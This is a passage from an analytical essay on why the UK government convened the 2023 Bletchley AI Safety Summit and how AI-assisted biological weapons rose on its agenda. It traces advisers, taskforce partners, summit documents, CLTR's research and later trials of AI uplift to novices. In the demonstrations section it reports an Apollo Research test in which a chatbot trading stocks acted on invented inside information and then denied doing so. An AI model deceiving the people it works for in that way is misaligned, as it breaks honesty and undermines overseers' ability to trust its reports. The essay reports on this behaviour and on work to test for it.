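The statement probably made it much easier to justify a summit that ministers already wanted. If it had prompted the summit, officials would have had only eight days before the announcement to agree on one and prepare Sunak to raise it with President Biden. Sunak remembered some civil servants being nervous about holding it at all, which makes such speed less likely. The March letter had made a more specific demand without producing anything comparable.

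The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, so Sunak was partly hearing from the same people twice.

Scientists also spoke to ministers in private. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI who had no company to promote, met Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, at some point after ChatGPT came out. According to Dunn, Hinton was most worried about persuasion. He pointed out that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligent machine could get people to do. This account does not show that Sunak heard about the meeting.

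### Advisers in Downing Street

De Zoete and Matt Clifford worked close to the prime minister that spring, de Zoete as an adviser in No 10 and Clifford as an outside adviser on the taskforce. They had access that think tanks in Whitehall mostly lacked. If Dunn is right, de Zoete chose which warnings Case heard.

Dunn describes the new technology department, the Office for AI, the Government Digital Service and several other bodies competing for control of AI policy, with none clearly in charge. One source told him that many civil servants in the new department had gone for months without an office, an email address or equipment. These conditions allowed a few people with the prime minister's attention to decide a great deal.

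This explanation is most convincing when combined with the first. According to Dunn, de Zoete's main contribution was to bring the companies and the government together. Without de Zoete, the government might have heard the same warnings later, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei would probably have had little trouble getting a meeting.

### Security officials and other think tanks

There is little public evidence of what security officials told the prime minister about AI and weapons, though "national security" was on his agenda on 24 May. The closest available evidence is an essay that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, wrote after the summit, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. In it, Martin placed himself with people who see AI as a set of separate and manageable problems, including wider access to biological weapons.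 But he thought the existential threat was "probably remote" and warned that "hype hurts security", because governments had once worried so much about a "Cyber 9/11" that they neglected everyday theft and disruption.

Martin had left government, and serving officials may have thought differently. If they shared his view, they might have encouraged Sunak to have models tested for dangerous abilities, but they would not have been the ones to persuade him that AI threatened humanity's survival.

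The Tony Blair Institute was a much larger think tank than CLTR, and its founder had access to almost anyone in politics, but the contacts Dunn describes came too late to explain what Sunak did in June 2023. In 2024 the institute estimated that AI could save the government £37 billion a year, and Blair was among those who talked to Keir Starmer about the technology. This was under another government and mostly about using more AI.

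CLTR and the two university centres are missing from Sunak's story of the decision and from TIME's account of the meeting. This does not prove much, since a former prime minister is more likely to remember three famous visitors than a briefing paper. That summer, CLTR replied to the white paper consultation in *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), praising parts of the plan and observing that "a lot has happened in the world of AI since March", including growing concern about risks to society as a whole.

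### The wish to lead

Sunak clearly wanted Britain to be influential in AI. When a reporter in Washington asked why a country as big as the United States should listen to a "mid-size country" on AI, he replied that Britain was a global leader in the field, according to Verdict (2023). In the summit press release, officials said that Britain ranked third in the world for AI and that leaving the European Union let it act faster. They also announced that Palantir, an American software company, would put its European headquarters for AI in London.

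The March white paper already set out plans for Britain to become an "AI superpower" and lead the international conversation, but at that stage leadership meant offering businesses attractive rules. The government's wish to lead therefore explains why Sunak responded to the warnings with a summit in Britain rather than by passing a law or backing an American initiative, but not why he chose safety as the subject.

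Downing Street's new view of AI did not change domestic regulation, perhaps because a summit let Sunak take the danger seriously without giving up the light rules he thought would attract companies.

### Who mentioned biological weapons

People near the prime minister gave him several reasons to worry about AI that spring, and biological weapons were rarely among them.

| Date in 2023 | Source | Reference to biology |
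|---|---|---|
| 29 March | White paper | "AI biosecurity risks", in one line |
| March | Open letter calling for a pause | Nothing on biological weapons |
| 24 April | Taskforce funding | Covid-19 vaccine taskforce as a model; AI for finding new drugs |
| 24 May | Joint statement on the Downing Street meeting | None, though "national security" could include it |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | Pandemics, as a comparison |
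| 5 June | Matt Clifford's television interview | AI can help create biological weapons |
| 7 June | Summit announcement | Pandemics, as a comparison |

Clifford gave the only clear warning. Two days before Sunak announced the summit, Clifford told TalkTV that people could use AI "today to create new recipes for bio weapons" or to launch large cyberattacks, according to the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns*. Newspaper coverage was more dramatic. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) said that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans". Clifford later said that such headlines did not reflect his views.

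Clifford knew some of the biosecurity advisers from his 2021 podcast on *Future Proof*, and in June 2023 he made an argument very like theirs. According to The National's *AI systems could kill many humans in two years without regulation* (2023), he compared early warnings about AI with the beginnings of Covid-19, when it was easy to dismiss an unfamiliar danger. He may well have learnt to think this way from the advisers. But the claim about biological weapons was not in *Future Proof*, and by 2023 he was working on AI policy and could have heard it from researchers, companies or officials.

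The companies may have raised biological weapons with Sunak on 24 May as part of a discussion of national security, but neither the joint statement nor Sunak nor TIME's sources mention it. On the podcast, Sunak said governments agreed at Bletchley to test models for biological, cyber and nuclear threats, but he was describing the summit's result, not his reason for calling it. The earlier warnings in Dunn's article were about other dangers. Altman demonstrated a faked voice, Hinton talked about persuasion, and a former official recalled an early fear that chatbots might "launch nuclear weapons".

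Officials working on AI had therefore heard the biological argument by the end of March, and someone advising Sunak had heard it by early June at the latest. Who told them is unknown, though it could have been CLTR, the companies or both. There is no sign that the argument decided the matter for Sunak. In public he instead repeated the comparison with pandemics, a simpler idea that anyone who had governed through Covid-19 could grasp at once. CLTR had been pressing a version of that comparison on ministers since 2021, but Sunak's officials took theirs from an American statement that the heads of the AI companies had signed.

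## Biological misuse in the Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley summit

Biological weapons seem to have played little part in Sunak's decision to call the summit, but within three months officials were using them to explain its purpose. On 4 September 2023 the UK government announced that delegates would concentrate on the dangerous capabilities of the most powerful AI systems. It gave only one example, the spread of information "which could undermine biosecurity", and did not mention that people might lose control of AI. Twelve weeks earlier, the government had published a Biological Security Strategy that did not mention AI-assisted weapons.

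### The taskforce's board and researchers

On 7 September the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, published that day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) justified the new name by warning that AI that writes software well could worsen cyberattacks and AI that models biology well could worsen biological threats. It wanted a neutral body to test for these abilities so that companies would not be "marking their own homework".

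The taskforce also announced the first seven members of its advisory board. Three were senior security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The two AI researchers were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. Matt Clifford was vice-chair. The last member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, was there to advise on how AI might be useful in medicine.

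None of the first seven members was a biosecurity specialist, and none came from the UK Health Security Agency. Those who knew most about threats to the country were experts on intelligence and technology rather than disease. The taskforce said more members would follow.

The research team had a similar bias. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped to plan the research. Other recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI, a measure that did not count experience in biology. When he arrived in June, the department had one frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience. The total reached 50 years by September, and the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put it at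 150 in its second progress report, on 30 October.

The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had experience of a biological emergency from running the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. But Hogarth recommended him for his skill in building teams.

### The partners

The taskforce got its biological expertise from outside. By the end of October it had 11 partner organisations.

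| Partner | Announced | Work for the taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | 7 September | Testing for catastrophic risks, such as a model copying itself |
| Redwood Research | 7 September | Supporting the same programme |
| RAND | 7 September | Supporting the same programme |
| Trail of Bits | 7 September | Cybersecurity |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 7 September | Tests of effects on society |
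| Center for AI Safety | 7 September | Links with other scientists |
| Advai, Faculty AI and Gryphon Scientific | October | AI's effect on people's abilities in specialised fields; weaknesses in safeguards |
| Apollo Research | 30 October | Loss of human control |
| OpenMined | 30 October | Technical systems for sharing safety research |

Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy on biological risks, was the only contractor that specialised in biosecurity. SystemTek's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023) does not list separate tasks for the three October contractors, but Gryphon presumably studied whether a chatbot could make someone better at dangerous biology. RAND, a large American research institute, also works on biosecurity, among many other subjects. Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, described the whole network as covering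 "biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour", which could give the impression that biology was a third of the work.

CLTR was not a partner, and neither were the two university centres. This is weak evidence about CLTR's standing with officials, because the taskforce wanted organisations that could design and run technical tests, and CLTR was a small policy think tank. It did get an invitation to Bletchley, where places were scarce. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees, includes it among the academic and civil society groups, along with the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. But the taskforce hired an American biosecurity firm to study AI, rather than the British advisers who had spent three years pressing ministers on biological threats.

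### The summit's scope

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's public introduction to the event, set out two kinds of risk for the summit to cover. One was misuse, with AI-assisted biological attacks and cyberattacks as the first examples. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to be aligned with their values. The introduction cited no evidence for either risk and said only that unchecked misuse could cause significant harm, including deaths.

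They left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and to each country's own laws. They wrote that they did this to avoid duplicating work, not to "minimise" those harms.

The definition of frontier AI covered general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, but some of the biological worry concerns AI-enabled biological tools, which are programs trained on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins. To address this, officials allowed the summit to consider a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities.

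In its programme of 16 October, the UK government named biosecurity and cybersecurity as the subjects of the first of eight roundtables. Separate sessions covered sudden jumps in AI's abilities, loss of control, and effects on society such as bias and disrupted elections. The session on society went beyond the two risks in the introduction.

### The discussion paper and its evidence

*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from the last week of October, gives the most detailed official account of AI and biology from before the summit. It divides the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and puts biological and chemical weapons first under misuse, ahead of cyberattacks and disinformation.

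They wrote that chatbots could already tailor scientific information to a user, give some help with designing laboratory experiments and correct mistakes in them. A model connected to laboratory robots could instruct them directly. AI-enabled biological tools could produce new proteins with simple functions. Developers often released these tools freely, which made safeguards hard to impose. A chatbot might in future make such tools easier for a beginner to use.

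Officials concluded that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, that the effect of current systems was "still limited" and that new laboratory work remained difficult. They also acknowledged that nobody knew whether a chatbot gave an attacker more help than a search engine, because studies "do not yet control for this". To find out, researchers would have to compare how far one group got with a chatbot and another with only the internet, because otherwise a chatbot that just repeats a textbook could look dangerous.

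There was little direct evidence behind this section. Six of its 16 footnotes cite the same report, which officials listed as "forthcoming", by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Isaac and Yassif (2023) and three co-authors published it in October as *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, and thanked the many experts they had interviewed. Interviews are a reasonable way to survey a new subject, but they record what specialists fear and cannot show what a novice could do with a chatbot.

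Officials also cited one study of whether language models could widen access to dangerous biotechnology. The papers they cited for their claims about robots and specialised software were mostly about chemistry. Officials relied on Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, for the difference between chatbots and biological tools, and he is a small link to the British advisers' circle. They used CLTR's joint paper with the Turing Institute in the passage on bias, but the footnotes on biology do not cite CLTR.

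Eight outside experts commented on the draft, including Bengio, Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about claims for AI. They specialised in AI, security or engineering safety rather than biology.

The evidence on cyberattacks was better, since officials could point to criminals who were already using AI for scams and to hackers who said ChatGPT had helped them rewrite malicious software. The evidence on loss of control was the weakest, and the government called the catastrophic version "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Biological misuse fell somewhere between the two. Nobody had seen it happen, but it did not require a new kind of machine with its own aims.

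### The security assessment and Sunak's speech

Alongside the discussion paper, the government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, an assessment that drew partly on intelligence. It gives biology much less prominence than the discussion paper does. Officials judged that digital risks such as cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images were the most likely to occur by 2025 and would have the greatest impact.

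Biological weapons appear with chemical and radiological weapons under "weapon instruction", the last of six significant risks. Officials thought generative AI could help violent groups or individuals assemble the knowledge for an attack. But an attacker would still need materials, equipment and "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. These barriers had been falling, and AI might make them fall faster. Even so, officials thought it "almost certain" (a probability of at least 95% on their scale) that terrorists' dependence on physical supplies would still hinder sophisticated attacks in 2025.

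The assessment has no footnotes, so readers cannot judge the intelligence behind it. It covered only about 18 months, and officials thought any extra danger from AI speeding up biotechnology would probably come after that.

Sunak used both papers in a speech on 26 October but changed the emphasis. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said they gave "a stark warning". The first danger he listed was that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, followed by terrorism, then cyberattacks, fraud and other crimes. He listed last the loss of control over a superintelligent machine, which he said could happen in "the most unlikely but extreme cases".

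Rishi Sunak almost reversed the priorities in the government's assessment. His officials had ranked digital risks highest for both likelihood and impact, at least until 2025, so the severity of the risks over that period doesn't explain his order. He may have been thinking further ahead, or he may have thought weapons made a stronger opening than fraud. He told the public not to lose sleep over losing control of AI, but didn't offer the same reassurance about weapons.

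Biological weapons also suited Sunak's case for government testing of AI. He said that companies should not be the only ones to test their models, since "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security", and then promised an AI Safety Institute to take over from the taskforce. His argument is stronger for biological weapons than for bias or misinformation, which universities and charities can study without access to secrets.

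### Demonstrations and roundtables

On the first day of the summit the taskforce gave ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The second progress report does not describe the experiments. In one of them, by Apollo Research, a chatbot acting as a stock trader received invented inside information, used it to buy shares and then denied using it. A minister later told the UK Parliament that the demonstrations and the discussion paper had informed delegates' view of which risks were urgent.

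François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired the roundtable on misuse. According to *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's summary of the day's discussions, his group concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The group expected the danger to grow as models improved, and called for global action.

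"Slightly easier" is a firmer claim than the government had made a week before, when it was unclear whether a chatbot added anything to a web search. The summary cites no new study. Officials had planned for Gryphon and the taskforce's other partners to contribute their findings to the roundtables, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks*, so the delegates may have relied on unpublished work. Or they may have been less careful in conversation than officials were in writing. The summary also puts cyberattacks and weapons in one sentence, so the better evidence on cyberattacks may have made the claim about weapons seem more certain.

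Josephine Teo of Singapore chaired the session on loss of control. Her group agreed that current models posed no existential risk but said nobody could rule it out for future ones. They discussed pausing some kinds of development, which went further than anything in the summary of the misuse session. Marietje Schaake of Stanford led a group on AI's effects on society. It called existing technology an existential threat to democracy and human rights, the day's strongest statement about current systems.

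### The chair's summary and the Declaration

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) does not mention biology. It reports that the roughly 150 participants found misuse, loss of control and possible leaps in AI's abilities "particularly pressing", but the only kinds of misuse it names are crime and interference in elections. It also records a call to tackle existing harms with as much energy as frontier risks.

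Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. The UK government's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), says that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and also named disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but cited no evidence and gave no probabilities.

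The Declaration refers to "biotechnology" and never uses the word "weapon". "Biotechnology" is broader and less alarming, and could include an accident in a laboratory that relied on AI. Read literally, "such risks" covers problems of control as well as misuse. The signatories may not have meant anything so precise, since diplomats often choose words that each government can interpret in its own way.

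### The dispute over present harms

Trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because it favoured speculative future risks over harm that AI was already doing, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners made a similar complaint in an open letter to Sunak and said that large technology companies dominated the event, according to the local news site NEN. Some people in the industry also told Tech Monitor that the summit served those companies' agenda.

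Government records give the critics some support. Officials and their partners held 24 events before the summit to gather opinions. A summary of these events, on another UK government page titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists participants' worries about faked videos, fraud, bias, jobs and autonomous weapons. Biosecurity comes up only in the last paragraph, where officials describe their own plans. Officials reported that participants "broadly agreed" with the frontier risks on the agenda, but the push to discuss biological weapons does not seem to have come from people outside government and the AI companies.

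Officials replied that other institutions were dealing with societal harms. This was true internationally but less convincing in the UK, where the government's March white paper on AI had proposed no new law. A worker rejected by a biased hiring program could reasonably ask why the risk of extinction needed a summit while her complaint had to wait for existing regulators.

The critics were less fair in treating every frontier risk as speculation. People have already attempted biological attacks, and an attack with AI's help would be a new version of the same threat. Researchers can measure parts of the danger by asking a model for help with a hard laboratory procedure and having experts mark the answers. This was the argument for the taskforce, which wanted evaluations by a neutral body instead of assurances from companies. The AI Safety Institute's first milestone was to build a process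 for testing the next generation of models.

In November 2023, though, officials were still arguing mainly that the danger could be tested, and had published no good test of it. They said they did not know whether chatbots gave attackers anything new. The critics were right that the government was emphasising a harm it had not yet shown to exist, while bias and fraud were well documented. Later work has made that emphasis look better. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, compares models with PhD-level scientists on laboratory procedures. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that the second edition of the international scientific report that delegates commissioned at Bletchley found growing concern about biological weapons, deepfakes and cyberattacks.

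The other defence of the emphasis on biological misuse was diplomatic. *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, had warned in September that consensus would be hard to reach. Biological misuse was one of the easier subjects. CSIS, an American foreign policy institute, wrote in its commentary *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that biological misuse "stands out as being an area of common focus in international governance". Sunak's officials had also defined the problem as misuse by non-state actors, so no government at the summit had to feel accused. A debate about surveillance or censorship would have been much harder to hold with both China and the United States attending.

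That is a good reason for a summit host to choose a subject, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the subject is. Governments might have agreed on biological weapons because agreeing committed them to so little.

### Biology and worries about loss of control

Some supporters of AI safety were less interested in weapons than in AI escaping human control, and they could have used biology to get that subject onto the agenda. A minister who found superintelligence absurd might still agree to test models for knowledge about pathogens, and the same tests might later reveal something about deception or autonomy.

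The order of events does not fit this explanation well. Sunak discussed existential threats with the heads of the AI companies in May, and his officials used the extinction statement in June to justify the summit. He quoted it again in October. Biology became prominent in September, when existential risk, the more controversial subject, was already on the agenda.

Loss of control remained a concern alongside biology. Officials left it out of the 4 September announcement, but it was one of the two risks in the summit's scope and had its own roundtable. The chair's summary included loss of control but omitted biology. The language did become milder. A commenter quoted in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was pleased with the text but noticed that it did not mention an AI takeover or human extinction. The phrase "issues of control" could refer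 to a faulty chatbot as well as a superintelligence that resists human control.

The taskforce's choice of researchers and partners suggests that it was at least as interested in loss of control as in weapons, although ministers liked to illustrate the danger in public with biological and cyber attacks. Christiano and Krueger both worked on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, and ARC Evals and Apollo Research studied models that might replicate themselves or deceive people. Gryphon was the only specialist in biosecurity.

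This may not have been a deliberate strategy. Few people in 2023 knew how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them had entered the field because they worried about loss of control. Any government that wanted such tests quickly would have hired some of the same people. The security officials on the board could recognise biological misuse as a danger, and testing for it required the same access to unreleased models that the alignment researchers wanted.

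On the second day of the summit, companies agreed to let governments help test their next models before release. *On the UK Summit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the main achievements as the promise of two more summits and the safety policies that the largest AI companies had published. Neither depended on settling whether terrorists using chatbots were a greater danger than AI systems that humans could not control.

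## The October 2023 report on AI and biological weapons, and what followed

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, CLTR published *Understanding AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*, by Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose of its biosecurity team. They examined how AI might help someone make a biological weapon, a connection neither *Future Proof* nor their response to the Biological Security Strategy had made.

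### From intention to release

By that autumn many people were warning that AI could help terrorists build biological weapons, but few said which part of the work it would make easier. In *Report launch*, their summary of the paper, Nelson and Rose wrote that they wanted to make "a more specific case". They split the process into steps, from a malicious intention to a deliberate release, and considered what AI might change at each. They hoped this would also show where governments and companies could intervene.

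Nelson had used steps like these before. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review of the research, describes a "biorisk chain" from a 2020 paper she wrote with her Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg. In that chain, someone who intends harm forms an idea, turns it into biological data such as a genome, makes a living organism from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it.

Dividing an attack into steps is useful because it shows that help with an easy step adds little to the chance of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 90% chance of finding the right information, a 5% chance of getting the laboratory work right and a 50% chance of releasing the result effectively. The chance of succeeding at all three is 2.25%. A chatbot that guarantees the information raises this only to 2.5%, but one that doubles the chance of success in the laboratory raises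 it to 4.5%. Testing a chatbot only on textbook questions may therefore measure the kind of help that matters least.

This calculation leaves out people who never attempt an attack. If AI makes an attack look feasible, more people may try, and that could matter as much as each attempt's chance of success. No experiment can measure this effect directly, because laboratory volunteers do not intend to hurt anyone.

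### Chatbots and specialised tools

Chatbots mainly affect how many people could do something dangerous, because they may spread knowledge that experts already have, for example by explaining a method or correcting a beginner's mistake. Specialised biological tools mainly affect how bad the worst harm could be, because they may let an expert do something new, such as designing a protein that does not exist in nature. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, calls these effects lowering "barriers to entry" and raising the "ceiling of harm".

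Nelson and Rose paid particular attention to specialised tools, sorting them by what they could do, how mature those abilities were and which uses carried a high risk of misuse. NTI (2023), a rival report published the same month, judged protein design the most mature use, with tools for designing whole genomes or organisms still in development. Some such sorting is necessary because most of the tools are useful and fairly harmless. A regulator who treated them all alike would hold up a lot of protein research and might still miss an immature tool that would matter more in a few years.

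NTI also gave reasons for doubt. Scientists had little data linking biological sequences to what they do, which limited how good the models could become. Users would still need some expertise and would have to check any design by experiment. Rose made a similar point to peers in April 2024, in the hearing recorded in the Science and Technology Committee's *Engineering biology* (2024). She said a specialised tool might help predict how a virus could evade immunity, but that was one piece of information in a long process, and she would not expect a biology undergraduate to manage the rest.

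The two kinds of AI also need different policies. A few large companies run the most capable chatbots and can block dangerous questions and watch for suspicious users. Nobody can do the same for a specialised tool once its developers have published it for anyone to download.

By 2026 the distinction had become less clear. AI agents, which plan tasks and operate other software, can run the specialised tools for a user. The Frontier Model Forum cites RAND tests in which agents chose suitable biological tools and began operating them. A beginner who could not run such a tool in 2023 might now ask an agent to do it.

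### Overstated or overlooked

Nelson and Rose warned that without a "calibrated understanding" people could overstate the threat or fail to recognise it. This is nearly useless as a prediction because it fits any outcome. But it was restrained for a think tank that exists to draw attention to extreme risks, and it came in the same month that Sunak put AI-assisted weapons first in his list of dangers.

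Some critics thought people were overstating the danger. The late 2024 review that described Nelson's chain found the existing studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that current chatbots and biological tools posed no immediate risk. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats* took the middle position that AI might not transform the danger, but could weaken the protection provided by the need for practical skill in dangerous work.

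### What the paper could still affect

The paper came too late to put biological weapons on the summit's agenda, which officials had announced in September. Nelson and Rose may have shown officials a draft or talked to them over the summer, but there is no public record of it.

Rose's account of her work suggests that the influence ran at least partly in the other direction. In April 2024 she told the Science and Technology Committee that she had spent two years at CLTR working on biological risks of every kind, and that in the past year her work had narrowed to deliberate misuse. Most of the team's work in that year was on DNA screening or on AI and the life sciences. That puts the change in about spring 2023, when Downing Street was also changing its mind about AI. Perhaps the biosecurity team and the prime minister were both reacting to ChatGPT. A team that turned to AI that spring seems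 unlikely to have persuaded the government to take AI seriously.

The paper could still affect what happened after the summit. Ministers had not decided everything the new AI Safety Institute would do, the summit had mostly not covered specialised tools, and Britain did not yet have guidance on DNA screening.

CLTR had access to AI companies and government officials. On 29 November, four weeks after the summit, Rose attended a private meeting in Washington on AI and biology, described in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023). The 51 participants included staff of the main AI companies and White House officials. Four officials from the Cabinet Office's National Security Secretariat joined remotely, and the organisers described the British group as responsible for carrying out recommendations from the Frontier AI Taskforce.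 The report cites Rose and Nelson's paper as evidence, though the citation is less significant because Rose had previously been a fellow at the centre.

Participants at the meeting discussed chatbots and similar models. They said little about specialised tools, the paper's main interest, except that these deserved attention soon. Most of the meeting's proposals were for American law.

### Evidence on chatbots

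In October 2023 British officials admitted that no study showed whether a chatbot gave an attacker more help than the internet did. RAND published such a study in January 2024. Researchers posing as terrorists planned a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. RAND found that the chatbots of the time did not measurably change the risk.

Rose told the peers about this study and a similar one by OpenAI. She accepted that AI had not helped much with planning, but planning was only one part of the process. A beginner whose cells will not grow usually has to ask a more experienced colleague. Rose thought a chatbot might one day answer at once and look at pictures of the results, which an internet forum could not do as well.

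Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The volunteers attempted, without instruction, five tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

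| Result | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The chatbots made no significant difference on the main measure, which was completing the three core tasks. The other results look slightly better for the chatbots. The group using them had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. A larger share of that group also got past 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that chatbots made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible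 range ran from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62.

This gives only weak support to Rose's idea about help at the lab bench. Two-fifths of the chatbot group never uploaded an image, and people who uploaded more images did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single chatbot, perhaps because it is easier to copy what someone does on video than to follow written advice. The models also gave many wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences.

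Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group would finish. So few people finished in either group that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The results make a very large effect unlikely, but they do not show that chatbots made no difference.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to find, and the volunteers never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they could not ask another person for help, as an attacker might, so the trial may have made the chatbots look more useful than they would be in a real attempt. The models are now well out of date, and the volunteers had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warned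 against using their figures to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that approved publication. AI companies would prefer a result that made their products look safe. But the researchers had registered their main measure beforehand, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, so there was little room to bias the main result.

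The British government's own tests sound more worrying. For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies. It published its first overview in December 2025, after testing more than 30 systems. It reported that models now did better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Non-experts with AI were also almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute's staff checked this in a real laboratory, and also said that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help from AI.

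Readers cannot tell from the fivefold figure alone how many people succeeded. A rise from 1% to 5% would be much less alarming than one from 15% to 75%. The statement that novices "can" succeed is also weaker than a comparison of novices with and without AI, because some of Hong and colleagues' volunteers succeeded without it.

The two sets of results are consistent if AI helps much more with writing a plan than with carrying it out. That would support Nelson and Rose's decision to assess each step of the process separately, since a single figure for "the risk from AI" would hide the difference. But the results may instead differ because the institute tested better models or more capable users.

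The international scientists who advise governments on AI have become more concerned over the same period. In October 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called the evidence on biological weapons "limited and contested". In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited controlled studies suggesting that AI gave substantially more help with weapons than the internet alone, but it still called for larger studies. Hong and colleagues published the largest study of this kind that same month.

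The case that AI raises biological risk is therefore a good deal stronger than when Sunak made it in 2023. How much AI raises the risk is still uncertain. The best public trial found little effect, but it used models that were already old when the results came out.

### Evidence on specialised tools

The way Nelson and Rose sorted the tools seems to have lasted better than anything else in their paper. In September 2025, CLTR and RAND Europe published a Global Risk Index that applied a similar method to 57 advanced tools. They rated 13 of the tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. RAND is now building a version that will update continually and warn governments about new tools.

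The wider survey behind these figures found 1,107 tools in 76 countries. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that almost as many had appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years together. Developers had made eight of the 13 dangerous "red" tools (61.5%) fully open source.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same percentages, but they evidently come from the same index, so the match is not independent confirmation. This reuse makes CLTR more influential than its size would suggest, and a mistake in its ratings would spread widely.

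A high rating does not mean someone could use the tool to cause a pandemic. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, judged in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that designing a new self-replicating pathogen was difficult at every stage. A virus is far more complicated than a single protein, and a model would have to predict how the virus's parts affect its ability to spread and cause disease.

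Later that year scientists used AI to design 16 new working viruses, several of them more infectious than the natural viruses they started from, according to BlueDot's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025). These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and have very small genomes. The National Academies' doubts about human pathogens may still hold, but the experiment came sooner than a reader of their report would have expected.

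### CLTR's proposals in 2024

In March 2024 CLTR turned its concern about specialised tools into advice for the government. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, made three recommendations:

- The AI Safety Institute should regularly assess the risk from biological tools, by reviewing scientific papers and consulting experts.
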